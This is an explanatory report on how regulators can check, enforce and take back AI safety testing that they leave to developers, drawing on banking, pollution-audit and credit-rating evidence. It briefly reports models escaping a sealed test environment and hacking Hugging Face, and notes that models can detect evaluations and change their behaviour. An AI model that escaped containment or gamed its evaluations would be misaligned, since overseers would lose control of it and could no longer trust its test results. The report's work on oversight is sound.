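# Regulators that leave safety testing to AI developers: checking, enforcing and taking back the work

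## What it means to hand safety testing to the developer

Companies that train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities, and many governments rely on those tests because they run few or none of their own. A regulator delegates a safety task when it leaves the task to another body, whether through a formal act, such as a licence or a contract, or by never building the means to do the task itself. Delegation has long been common in other industries. Aircraft makers certify parts of their own designs, and private inspectors sign off buildings. It is still unclear whether a regulator that has delegated AI testing can later check that a developer kept its promises, punish it if it did not, and do the testing itself.

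A case from July 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a frontier developer, or lab, which means it trains the most capable general-purpose models. On 9 July it published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three new models. It treated all three as "High" for cybersecurity risk on its own scale and reported that none reached "Critical", the top level. The evidence came from its own tests. OpenAI wrote in its public announcement that in trials on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the flagship model, Sol, found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack by itself "under the conditions tested". The company added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model.

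A regulator deciding that day whether to believe the rating would have wanted to know which tools and how large a budget Sol had in the browser trials, how hard the testers had pushed it, and exactly what OpenAI meant by "Critical". All of that information was held inside OpenAI.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a sealed test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) collected the reactions in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*. Under OpenAI's published policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. Tyler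 Johnson, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models met this standard on a plain reading. He conceded that the wording left room for dispute, since the policy refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones in this attack may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models had met the standard, but promised a technical report. The break-in alone does not show that the July rating was wrong, because a stronger model took part and the system card covered only the GPT-5.6 family. But a regulator that had accepted the rating would have had no evidence of its own to settle whether the models were Critical.

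The browser trials were *safety evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. A *commitment* is a developer's stated undertaking to test, report, mitigate or hold back a model, whether voluntary or required by law. OpenAI made one when it pledged to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The rating of Sol is a finding, not a commitment. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety policies, makes the same distinction. It counts sentences in which the developer promises, plans or describes a standing practice, and leaves out reports of past evaluations. This rule is generous because it includes sentences with "may" and "could", which a developer can hardly break.

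*Verification* means finding out whether a developer kept a commitment, using evidence the developer does not control. *Enforcement* means penalizing a developer that broke its commitment, or making it stop. OpenAI's pledge to halt shows why enforcement depends on verification. The pledge takes effect only when OpenAI itself rates a model Critical, so an outsider who cannot verify the rating cannot tell whether there was a breach to punish.

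### Checking, punishing and taking the work back

A regulator that delegates testing may keep the power to check the results, to punish, and to take the work back. It can hold any one of these powers without the others. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which separates the first two. Someone must be able to observe the agent's conduct (information), make the agent justify it before a competent body (debate), and impose consequences if the justification fails (judgment). Information and debate correspond to checking, and judgment to punishing. The definition has no equivalent of taking the work back, because all three parts leave the agent in the job.

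*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and probes their safeguards, but only on models that companies choose to submit. The institute has no statutory mandate and cannot compel changes to a model based on its findings. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the study that have an evaluation body, only the European Union has one that can act on its results, the European AI Office.

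California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is in nearly the opposite position, because he went to court to punish OpenAI before the state could find out for itself what happened. He sued on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes and to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he also says nobody knows the true extent of the violations, and that he blames OpenAI's lack of transparency for this. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and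 redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and has worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

To take safety testing back from developers, a regulator needs legal authority and people who can do the testing. The European AI Office has the authority to demand information from developers, run its own evaluations and have a model withdrawn from the market. But Schwab and colleagues cite a warning that the Office has too few resources for its mandate. If so, developers may end up leading the implementation of its code of practice.

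### Who can do the testing

The delegated body is whoever does the task in the regulator's place. Several kinds of body can fill this role, some more independent of the developer than others. In self-testing, the least independent arrangement, the company's own staff run the tests, score them and report the result. In a slightly more independent arrangement, some of the company's employees act for the regulator while the company still pays them, as in US aviation under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

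The next option is an outside auditor whom the developer picks and usually pays. Under some proposals, the state would license these auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but the developer would normally still choose which one to use. A looser version already exists, in that OpenAI let outside groups test GPT-5.6 Sol before release. One of them, SecureBio, reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. So an invited tester can publish unwelcome results. SecureBio also thanked OpenAI for the opportunity and said it hoped for more, but OpenAI decides whether to invite it again.

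The next testers, in order of increasing distance from the developer, are an auditor the state appoints, an industry body that several developers support jointly, and a public tester, meaning a government body with its own staff. The industry body's place in this order is debatable. It is at arm's length from any single company, but where only a handful of labs exist and all fund it, it may be less independent than a state-appointed auditor.

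Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared four of these types on independence, resources, competence and access, drawing on nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and finance. A company's internal auditors serve private interests, but they have resources at hand, know the product and have full access. An auditor selected by the company has reason to be lenient because it wants to be hired again. A state-appointed auditor also wants to be reappointed, which gives it reason to do good work, though public tendering makes the arrangement slow to adjust. Public bodies face public scrutiny and can obtain access through security clearances and legal mandates, but their resources are inflexible and they tend to build expertise only where the public cares about the risk. Stein and colleagues call these profiles idealised and note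 that many state-appointed auditors have conflicts of interest in practice because they also sell consulting.

A regulator can divide the job among several bodies. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In US nuclear cybersecurity, plant operators' internal auditors help collect the evidence, while public bodies judge it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes a finer split for companies that deploy AI systems. The deployer declares how its system performs, an independent adjudicator draws and seals the audit sample, and the regulator sets the tolerable error rate. App stores, cloud platforms and insurers would then demand the record as a condition of service. This would make them the verifiers in practice, and the proposal leaves open who would govern them.

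### Why regulators delegate, and the information problem

The strongest arguments for delegating safety testing are expertise and access. A lab's staff know how the model behaves and can inspect it in ways the lab may not allow outsiders. Cost is another argument, since Stein and colleagues estimate, as a rough first approximation, that public bodies in jurisdictions as large as the US or the EU may need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. Governments also cannot hire as fast as labs, and the list of capabilities worth testing keeps growing. Some governments have little choice but to delegate. The jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied host no frontier developer and have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax.

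All of these advantages come from the developer knowing more than the regulator, but that also creates a problem. Stein and colleagues point out that any auditor has to obtain information that the audited party controls and then verify that party's claims. The regulator could tolerate knowing less if the developer wanted the same answer, but the developer may want a different one. OpenAI, for example, assigned the rating itself, and a rating of Critical would have obliged it to stop development.

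Developers do not always choose the lower risk rating. When OpenAI launched an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, it treated the model as High for cybersecurity while saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that threshold. In the dispute over wording that followed, the Midas Project claimed that a High rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had skipped them. OpenAI replied that these were required only for models that could also work independently over long periods, an ability it said this model had not shown. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called the Midas Project's reading wrong and its own wording "ambiguous". OpenAI had written the rule, run the tests and interpreted the rule. A developer could do all of this in good faith and still leave a regulator with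 only its word to rely on.

AI testing also has a problem that older industries mostly lack. Rost notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and he argues that even full access to a model's internals and training logs does not remove the problem. If he is right, the developer's knowledge of its own model is less reliable than supporters of delegation assume. The July escape happened during a test that OpenAI had designed and was running.

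### How common self-testing is in AI rules

Schwab and colleagues have produced the best count so far, mapping AI rules in nineteen countries and the European Union as they stood on 30 July 2026. They found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Ninety of these, about two thirds, provide for self-assessment. Thirty allow an independent third party to do the assessment, and the two groups overlap because some rules offer a choice.

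Five researchers searched statutes, regulators' guidance, national strategies and bills, working only from the primary texts. They normally made one record for each section of a document. They counted a provision only if it directed an identified actor to measure or check something specific. A requirement for annual audits, for example, did not qualify if it left out what the audits examine. For each record, the researchers coded the type of test, its timing, who performs it, what it examines, and whether the evaluator is independent of the party being evaluated. The 90 and the 30 come from that last field. For most records, a language model, Claude Opus, located the passage and proposed the codes, and a researcher checked every field against the source before accepting it. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

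The figure of 90 covers more than labs testing their own models. Forty-three of the 136 provisions fall on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and 40 on providers, which supply them, so much of the self-assessment is a bank or a public agency examining a tool it has bought. The study also uses "verification" loosely, for any audit or certification of a claim, including one based on the company's own documents. Long documents with many sections count for more than short ones; for example, 13 of Australia's 25 provisions come from New South Wales. The study leaves out the United States and China, where the frontier developers are, and excludes nearly all voluntary codes, so OpenAI's framework would not appear in it. It records only the written provisions, which may differ from what organisations do.

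Even so, only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and just two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the company that built the model to evaluate it. The great majority of provisions that call for safety testing name the test but give no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure, so whoever runs the test also decides what counts as passing.

### Sunk capacity and reversal time

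Two working definitions help with the question of taking testing back. Neither is an established term.

*Sunk capacity* is the staff, tools and know-how that build up in one organisation and do not move to another when the task does. A lab that tests its models for hacking ability builds up a test harness (the software, tools, prompts and budget it uses to run the model), and changing any part of it changes the score. The lab also gains staff who can tell whether a model failed at a task or stopped because a tool broke. A law could oblige the lab to hand over the software, but the staff would stay unless the regulator could hire them. Stein and colleagues treat the rarity of auditors' skills, which they gauge by market salary, as one of the conditions that shape who does the auditing.

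*Reversal time* is the time between the decision to take testing back and the point when the regulator can do it to the required standard. The term fits AI loosely, since most regulators have never done this testing and would be starting from nothing. A statute can immediately give them the power to test, but they would still need time to build the ability. The required standard also changes in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and by July it was describing the GPT-5.6 models as "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability". A regulator that needed two years to assemble a team would have to be ready to test the models that labs were building by then.

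## Deciding which tests to hand over

A regulator that relies on developers can still choose which tests to give them. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes and used the comparison to develop a three-step method for choosing. Eight of the regimes are American and cover the airworthiness of civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

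### Seven factors and their measures

The researchers rated each field low, medium or high on seven factors. Most of these factors are hard to observe directly, so the researchers used public data as stand-ins. They rated advanced AI in 2024 using the same method, but gave a range for most factors because the industry was so new.

| Factor | Stand-in measure | Rating for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk uncertainty: how poorly people understand the risk | Length of the relevant international technical standards, and the share still in development | High, possibly medium |
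| Harm to third parties | Impact and likelihood of a related accident in the UK's National Risk Register | Low or high, depending on the scenario |
| Verification cost: the effort of establishing that a company complies | How invasive the test is, from a simulation up to trials in real use | Medium, possibly high |
| Information sensitivity: the damage if the audit's information leaked | How strictly government rules restrict access to information about the product | Low, possibly high |
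| Skill specificity: how rare the auditors' skills are | Salary in a comparable job, with anything above $150,000 a year counting as high | High, possibly medium |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index, with anything above 1,000 counting as high | High, possibly medium |
| Public salience: how much the public cares about the risk | Number of Google News results over five years | Medium |

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared market shares of the firms in an industry, so it is high when a few large firms hold most of the market. For AI, the researchers assumed six firms, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each, which gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875.

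Some of the stand-ins are poor matches. The researchers found no AI event in the risk register, and the closest event they found for medical software was an accident involving dangerous goods.

Each field's score is the average of its ratings, with low counted as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. Apart from AI, scores ranged from 1.43 for company accounts and radio devices to 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity. AI scored somewhere between 1.7 and 2.86. A regulator could use those numbers to justify treating AI testing much like credit ratings, which scored 1.5, or more strictly than nuclear cybersecurity. Half of AI's range comes from the ratings for harm to third parties and information sensitivity. A low rating for harm is harder to defend after the Hugging Face break-in than it was in 2024.

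### From the factors to an auditor

Stein and colleagues' method starts with criticality, which combines how uncertain the risk is, how much it could harm third parties, how much verification costs and how sensitive the information is. When criticality is high, the auditor should be a public body or a state-appointed one. A lenient auditor does the most damage where outsiders bear the harm and nobody can cheaply repeat the check. Stein and colleagues would let the company pick its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the test follows a standard procedure.

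The next step is to ask who can do the tests most efficiently, meaning who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them most easily. The answer depends mainly on how many audits there will be and how rare the skills are. There are far too many kinds of radio device for the US regulator to test each one, so private bodies do most of the testing. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and training a top model is extremely expensive, so the number of audits may stay low enough for a public body to handle, even if it works slowly.

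The final step is to choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit the audit. An independent public body suits a highly critical audit, and private firms that can expand quickly suit a routine one in a crowded market.

The nine fields fit this logic only loosely. For nuclear plants, aircraft, medical software and online platforms, regulators help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For power grids, radio devices, company accounts and credit ratings, they do little beyond writing the rules. Stein and colleagues link the difference to criticality and market concentration. But their ratings for the five factors average 2.0 for online platforms, defence contractors and power grids, even though the regulator takes part in all three stages for platforms, two for defence contractors and one for power grids. Something other than these factors must explain the difference.

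The researchers acknowledge most of the method's weaknesses. There are only nine cases, the cut-offs between low, medium and high are "somewhat arbitrary", and history and politics also shaped who does the auditing. The most serious limit is that they never measured whether any of the regimes worked. They describe who audits whom and assume, following Claude Ménard's work on hybrid organisations, that a regime works when the auditor suits the conditions. If some of these industries chose badly, regulators who followed the method could repeat their mistakes.

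### Handing over the collecting and keeping the rest

A regulator can hand over some parts of an audit and keep others. If the audit uses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, designing it means choosing or writing the tasks and building the software for them. Collecting the evidence means running the model through the tasks, which can take a lot of engineering. Judging means deciding what the results show, whether to order more tests or fixes, and what to write in the report.

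Collecting test results is the easiest part to hand to a lab, because the lab has the model, the computers and the engineers. The regulator could write the tasks, specify the model's tools and budget, and set the pass mark in advance. The lab would run the tests and return complete logs, and the regulator would decide what they showed. Nuclear cybersecurity already works somewhat like this. But most of the AI testing rules that Schwab and colleagues mapped set no pass mark, so whoever runs the test also judges the results.

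Even if a regulator designs the tests and judges the results, a lab that runs the tests also sees them and could train its model to pass. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose secure test environments that the company can neither observe nor influence. They also suggest planting marker data in the test set so that an auditor can detect whether the company trained a model on it. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one secure system, OpenMined's PySyft, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

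The regulator would also depend on the lab's equipment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and access to the model. It studied published documents on twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence.

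The same researchers found a similar division of labour in joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. For a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and no document shows that Kenya ran a model. A regulator may have an advantage over these evaluators because the law can give it access that a developer cannot withdraw. It would still need its own computers and staff to run a test when it doubted a result.

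Staff who only read logs may also lose the skill to judge them, or never learn it. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies carry out AI audits themselves, partly to build expertise. They found that regulators in aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity first learned from continued access to information. This let the regulators write more standardised guidelines, and over time private auditors could take over some of the work. In AI the order has been reversed, with labs doing most of the testing before regulators have learned how.

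### Four AI tasks

Running standard benchmarks is the safest task to hand over. It requires only an ordinary customer's access, much of it is automated, and the results are seldom sensitive. Stein and colleagues would leave it to private auditors under public oversight. If the regulator doubts a score, it can rerun the benchmark, provided it has the same model version and test harness. But a rerun will not reveal faults in the benchmark itself. Brundage and colleagues list several, including poor-quality questions, material that has leaked into training data, and tests that do not measure what they are meant to. The regulator should therefore choose the benchmarks itself.

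A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack differs on nearly every factor. It requires specialists in biology or cybersecurity as well as machine-learning engineers. The testers may need to see the model's internal workings or use a version without safeguards, and their results could help someone misuse the model. For such tests, Stein and colleagues want a public body directly involved, perhaps in a joint team with state-appointed experts and senior people from the lab.

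The most worrying error in such a test is false reassurance, since a model may fail only because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Brundage and colleagues warn that short audits through an ordinary interface miss abilities that take skill to draw out. OpenAI's browser trials of Sol did not rule out this error. The lab could run part of such a test, but the regulator should set the conditions and have its own people take part.

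A security audit checks whether outsiders could steal the model or tamper with it. Stein and colleagues suggest private auditors under public oversight, because security auditing is already mature in other industries. They also say that security audits of AI labs touch on national security, which favours a public auditor. A regulator could split the audit. Private firms would check ordinary controls, such as logins and the public interface, while a public or state-appointed team examined how the lab protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that a lab can protect its public interface well while leaving its training systems exposed, and that thieves have taken research from at least two frontier companies.

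A governance review covers who can approve a release, how the company assesses risks and what it would do in an emergency. Stein and colleagues would leave this to private auditors too, because much of the work is reading documents, which compliance auditors already know how to do. But staff may not follow the process the documents describe. In the lightest kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors rely heavily on the company's own statements and cannot detect this. In a deeper audit, they examine release checklists and decision records, and interview staff in several departments.

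The regulator should keep the judging in a governance review, because company rules are often open to interpretation, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

Dividing the work into tasks can leave some risks unexamined. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the company as a whole, because every part can pass while the whole remains unsafe. An audit of the flagship model may miss a riskier one that the lab uses internally. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when other software gives it tools and lets it work for long periods. They propose a lead auditor who takes responsibility for combining the findings. A regulator that gave four tasks to four bodies would have to combine their findings itself or appoint someone to do it.

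### The case for mostly private auditing

Brundage and colleagues would hand over more testing than Stein's method allows. They want private auditors, whether commercial or non-profit, to do most frontier auditing, including tests that need deep access to the model. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, adapt to new kinds of model and keep up with the industry. They also argue that private auditing stops any single institution from gaining too much power over AI. Governments would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones, much as they do in financial auditing.

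Both papers recommend private auditors for routine work and public oversight of those auditors. Robert Trager of Oxford is an author of both, although the 2026 paper notes that its authors do not all endorse every claim. The 2026 paper sets out four levels of assurance, from a few weeks of testing with limited access up to continuous checks that could catch deliberate deception. At the top level, which is not yet feasible, government involvement is "likely necessary" for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. The remaining dispute is over who should run the deep tests for dangerous capabilities over the next few years.

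The claim that governments cannot hire fast enough is plausible, but Brundage and colleagues give no figures for it in their case for private auditing. Stein and colleagues cite research against it, which found that public bodies have historically built the skills they needed even when they competed with private employers. More than 70% of staff on the US Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams are technical specialists. But Stein and colleagues concede that public bodies may lack niche expertise, and that shortages have already limited AI auditing.

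Private auditors have hiring problems too. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are few experts and that many own shares in the labs. With so few frontier labs, an audit firm may also find it hard to avoid depending on one or two clients. The paper cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. It urges the industry to make progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that do not leave them financially dependent on the companies they audit. Some of its authors work at organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from a larger audit market.

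Supporters of private auditing would need to show that private firms recruit faster, keep up with new models, and report faults their clients would rather hide. They would also need to show that a regulator with few testers of its own can recognise a bad audit. One way to find out would be to have a private team and a public team test the same model separately, then compare what each missed.

Supporters of public auditing would need to show that an agency can prepare new tests before the next model makes the old ones obsolete. They would also need to show that public involvement leads to fewer failures in industries with similar risks, which Stein and colleagues' nine cases cannot establish. Stein and colleagues rank aviation among the fields with the most public involvement, yet Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a lesson in the dangers of excessive self-certification.

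### Noticing a wrong result and resuming the task

Stein's three steps help a regulator choose an auditor, but they don't cover how to recover from a bad choice. To plan for that, the regulator needs to ask whether it could detect a wrong result without relying on the developer's word, and whether it could resume the work in time to test the next important model. Resuming is hardest where the lab has invested heavily in the capacity to do the work. If the answer to both questions is no, the regulator should keep doing some of the testing itself, even if the lab could do it better and more cheaply.

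The answers below are judgments based on the arguments above. They assume a regulator with a small technical staff and a legal right to access the model and the company's records.

| Task | What to hand over | Could the regulator notice a wrong result? | Could it resume the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | Running the tests | Usually, by rerunning them on the same model version with the same harness | Yes, quickly |
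| Biological or cyber capability test with deep model access | Part of the running, with public testers present | Rarely, unless its own specialists also test the model | Only slowly, because it would need scarce specialists and secure facilities |
| Security audit | Checks of ordinary controls | Partly: trial break-ins expose weak controls, but a real theft may stay hidden | Mostly, by hiring existing security firms, though protection of model weights would take longer |
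| Governance review | Gathering documents and interviewing staff | Partly, by comparing decision records with what staff say | Yes, with compliance auditors |

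## Choosing between the developer, a hired auditor and a public tester

Any organization that tests a model for the regulator may get the answer wrong, by accident or on purpose. The regulator's options then depend on who chose and paid the tester, who holds the evidence, whether another organization could take over, and what the tester loses by being wrong. The table compares typical arrangements for the main candidates on these points, though actual arrangements vary.

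| Body | Who selects and pays it | Who holds the evidence | Can the regulator replace it? | What it loses by being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer, through its own staff | The developer | No, because only the developer has the model | Its reputation, and damages if a victim sues and wins |
| An auditor the developer hires | The developer | The developer, plus whatever the auditor may copy | Yes, if another qualified auditor exists | Its reputation and any licence |
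| An auditor the state assigns | The state selects it, and a central fund pays | The developer, the auditor and the regulator | Yes, on the same condition | Future assignments, and any bonus for accuracy |
| An industry body | The member companies, jointly | The members, plus whatever they share | With difficulty, because the state would have to build a rival | The trust of its members or the public |
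| An insurer | The developer, through its premiums | The developer, plus whatever the insurer demands | Yes, if another insurer will take the risk | Its own money, when it pays claims |
| A public tester | The government | The developer and, if the law gives it access, the tester | Slowly, by building up another agency | Public trust, but seldom money |

A regulator has the fewest options when the developer does the testing. If a licensed auditor does poor work, the regulator can withdraw its licence and bring in another. It cannot replace the developer in this way, because nobody else has the model. It may be able to fine the developer, block a release or require the developer to admit outside testers. But those testers will still depend on the developer, so a developer that tested badly will still be involved in every later test.

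The power to replace a tester helps only if the regulator finds out that the tester was wrong. There is little direct evidence yet on how often AI labs or their auditors skew results. There is better evidence from banking, pollution control and credit rating, where researchers could compare what testers reported with what turned out to be true.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with their own capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Older international rules set a fixed capital charge for each broad class of loan. The Basel II agreement, introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. A bank needed more capital if its estimates were higher, so it bore the consequences of its own measurements, much as OpenAI would have to stop development if it rated its own model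 Critical.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 1,603 banks in Germany. Of these, 45 applied to use their own models, and those 45 banks made about half the loans. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, the supervisor examined the model before approving it, and the bank had to revalidate it every year.

Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, over a period of up to five years, which made it possible to compare different banks' estimates for the same firm. A firm might have borrowed from two of the 45 banks, each of which estimated the chance that it would default in the coming year. At one bank, the loan was in an approved portfolio, so the estimate determined how much capital the bank needed. At the other, the portfolio was still waiting for approval, so the estimate did not affect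 the capital requirement.

The estimates were 22% to 29% lower at the bank where they counted toward the capital requirement. For a borrower whose true chance of default was 0.38%, the median in the sample, that bank would report about 0.27% to 0.30%. At the median, the capital requirement falls by 12.5% to 17.5%, less than the estimate does. Behn and colleagues also roughly calculated that if the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital across all the approved portfolios, an increase of 76%.

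An honest mistake would not explain the pattern well. The estimates were lowest at banks short of capital. The gap was also widest for low-risk borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. The banks also charged higher interest on loans in the approved portfolios, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier than they had reported.

Even so, Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. The banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio won approval, and the problem was worse in loans they issued after the reform. Behn and colleagues think the reform changed the banks' incentives and so made the models less accurate, an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in it. A lab's testers could go wrong in the same way without falsifying anything. They might stop looking for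 problems once they had a reassuring result, or choose the less demanding of two reasonable methods.

The German case also gives regulators reason to doubt a lab's results even when they have approved its test method. Supervisors approved each of these models individually, and the estimates were still too low. Many banks ran more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which made strategic choices hard to spot. Underreporting was worse under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. This supports fixing as many of the test conditions as possible before a lab begins testing.

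An outside comparison may also help. Behn and colleagues found less underreporting for borrowers that also had an external agency's rating, and suggest that banks feared the supervisor would notice a discrepancy. But only 0.1% of the firms had such a rating, so this is weak evidence.

AI regulators would find it harder to catch a similar bias. Researchers could compare the German estimates with actual defaults, and within a few years they could see that the estimates had been too low. If a lab estimates that its model is very unlikely to help someone build a biological weapon, there may never be enough cases to check the estimate against. Several German banks also lent to the same firm, so researchers could compare their estimates, whereas usually only one company assesses a lab's unreleased model.

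Banking supervisors also had a fallback, because the fixed capital charge applied until they approved a bank's risk model, so they could take their time. An AI regulator could create a similar fallback by treating a new frontier model as dangerous until someone other than the developer showed that it was not. Delay would then cost the developer money, which would give it a reason to cooperate with the outside tester.

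### Auditors chosen by the plants they inspected

The obvious alternative to self-testing is an outside tester. The Indian state of Gujarat took this approach in 1996. Government inspections seemed to be failing, so the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board.

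The system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. Audit teams needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But the board's review of auditors was mostly a formality. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably weren't taking the measurements at all.

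*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment run with the board on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half the plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years, while the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

The new rules made several changes together. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements at the same spots. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that these "back-checks" covered a random 20% of audit visits. In the second year, auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately. In the final season,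 the researchers back-checked a random sample of the other plants to find out how honest the ordinary auditors were.

Under the old rules, auditors' reports showed plants complying with a pollution limit 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty policies, reports that the auditors found 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 of those 29 percentage points. Plants also polluted less. Most of that reduction came from the worst water polluters, which the board was most likely to punish.

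Some auditors in Gujarat worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more truthfully at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. A certificate did not make an auditor reliable, and the terms of the job mattered a great deal. This is important for AI because many proposals rely on licensing to keep out bad auditors.

Auditors lied most about the pollutants where a bad reading was most likely to bring a penalty. German banks also understated risk most where they had the most to gain. A regulator with few staff should therefore concentrate its own checks on tests whose results could delay or stop a release.

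The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes helped most. They could assess only the accuracy bonus separately, because it came a year later, and they found that it also helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other countries or to sectors such as finance.

They might not carry over fully to AI either. A second team can measure a chimney's actual smoke level within days. If a second team gets a more alarming result from an AI model, the first team may have been lenient or may just have had worse tools. A regulator that paid testers for accuracy would have to decide which result was accurate. It could plant known flaws in a test version of a model and pay testers for each one they found, but this would show only that they could find flaws of that kind.

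The pollution board later decided to assign auditors at random and pay them a set fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. So a regulator can take back the choice of auditor after leaving it to companies for over a decade. This is much easier than taking back the testing itself, because the auditors already have the skills and only their client changes.

### Credit ratings before 2008

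Credit rating agencies judge how likely a bond is to be repaid. Before the financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage-backed investments usually chose and paid the agencies that rated them. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that an agency that refused a top rating would lose the business to a competitor willing to give one. The agencies also had government approval, as IVOs would.

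Collateralised debt obligations are investments made from bundles of loans or bonds. Standard & Poor's rated some of them AAA, its safest grade, between 2005 and 2007, and by mid-2009 it had downgraded 80% of these to below investment grade, according to an International Monetary Fund figure cited by Duflo and colleagues. This figure alone does not prove the agency was biased, since almost everyone underestimated how far house prices could fall.

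Two other studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to showing bias. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared the team that issued ratings at one agency with the team that monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Both studies fit what happened in Gujarat, but neither was an experiment, so other differences between the teams or agencies may explain part of the gap.

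In response, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree in 2008 to be paid in advance, which reduces the temptation for companies to pay only for a good rating. Federal laws restricted the other services that agencies and auditors could sell to the companies they assessed. According to Duflo and colleagues, as of 2012 no reform had stopped companies from choosing their own auditor, so they could still shop for a favourable one.

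### Licensed verifiers for AI

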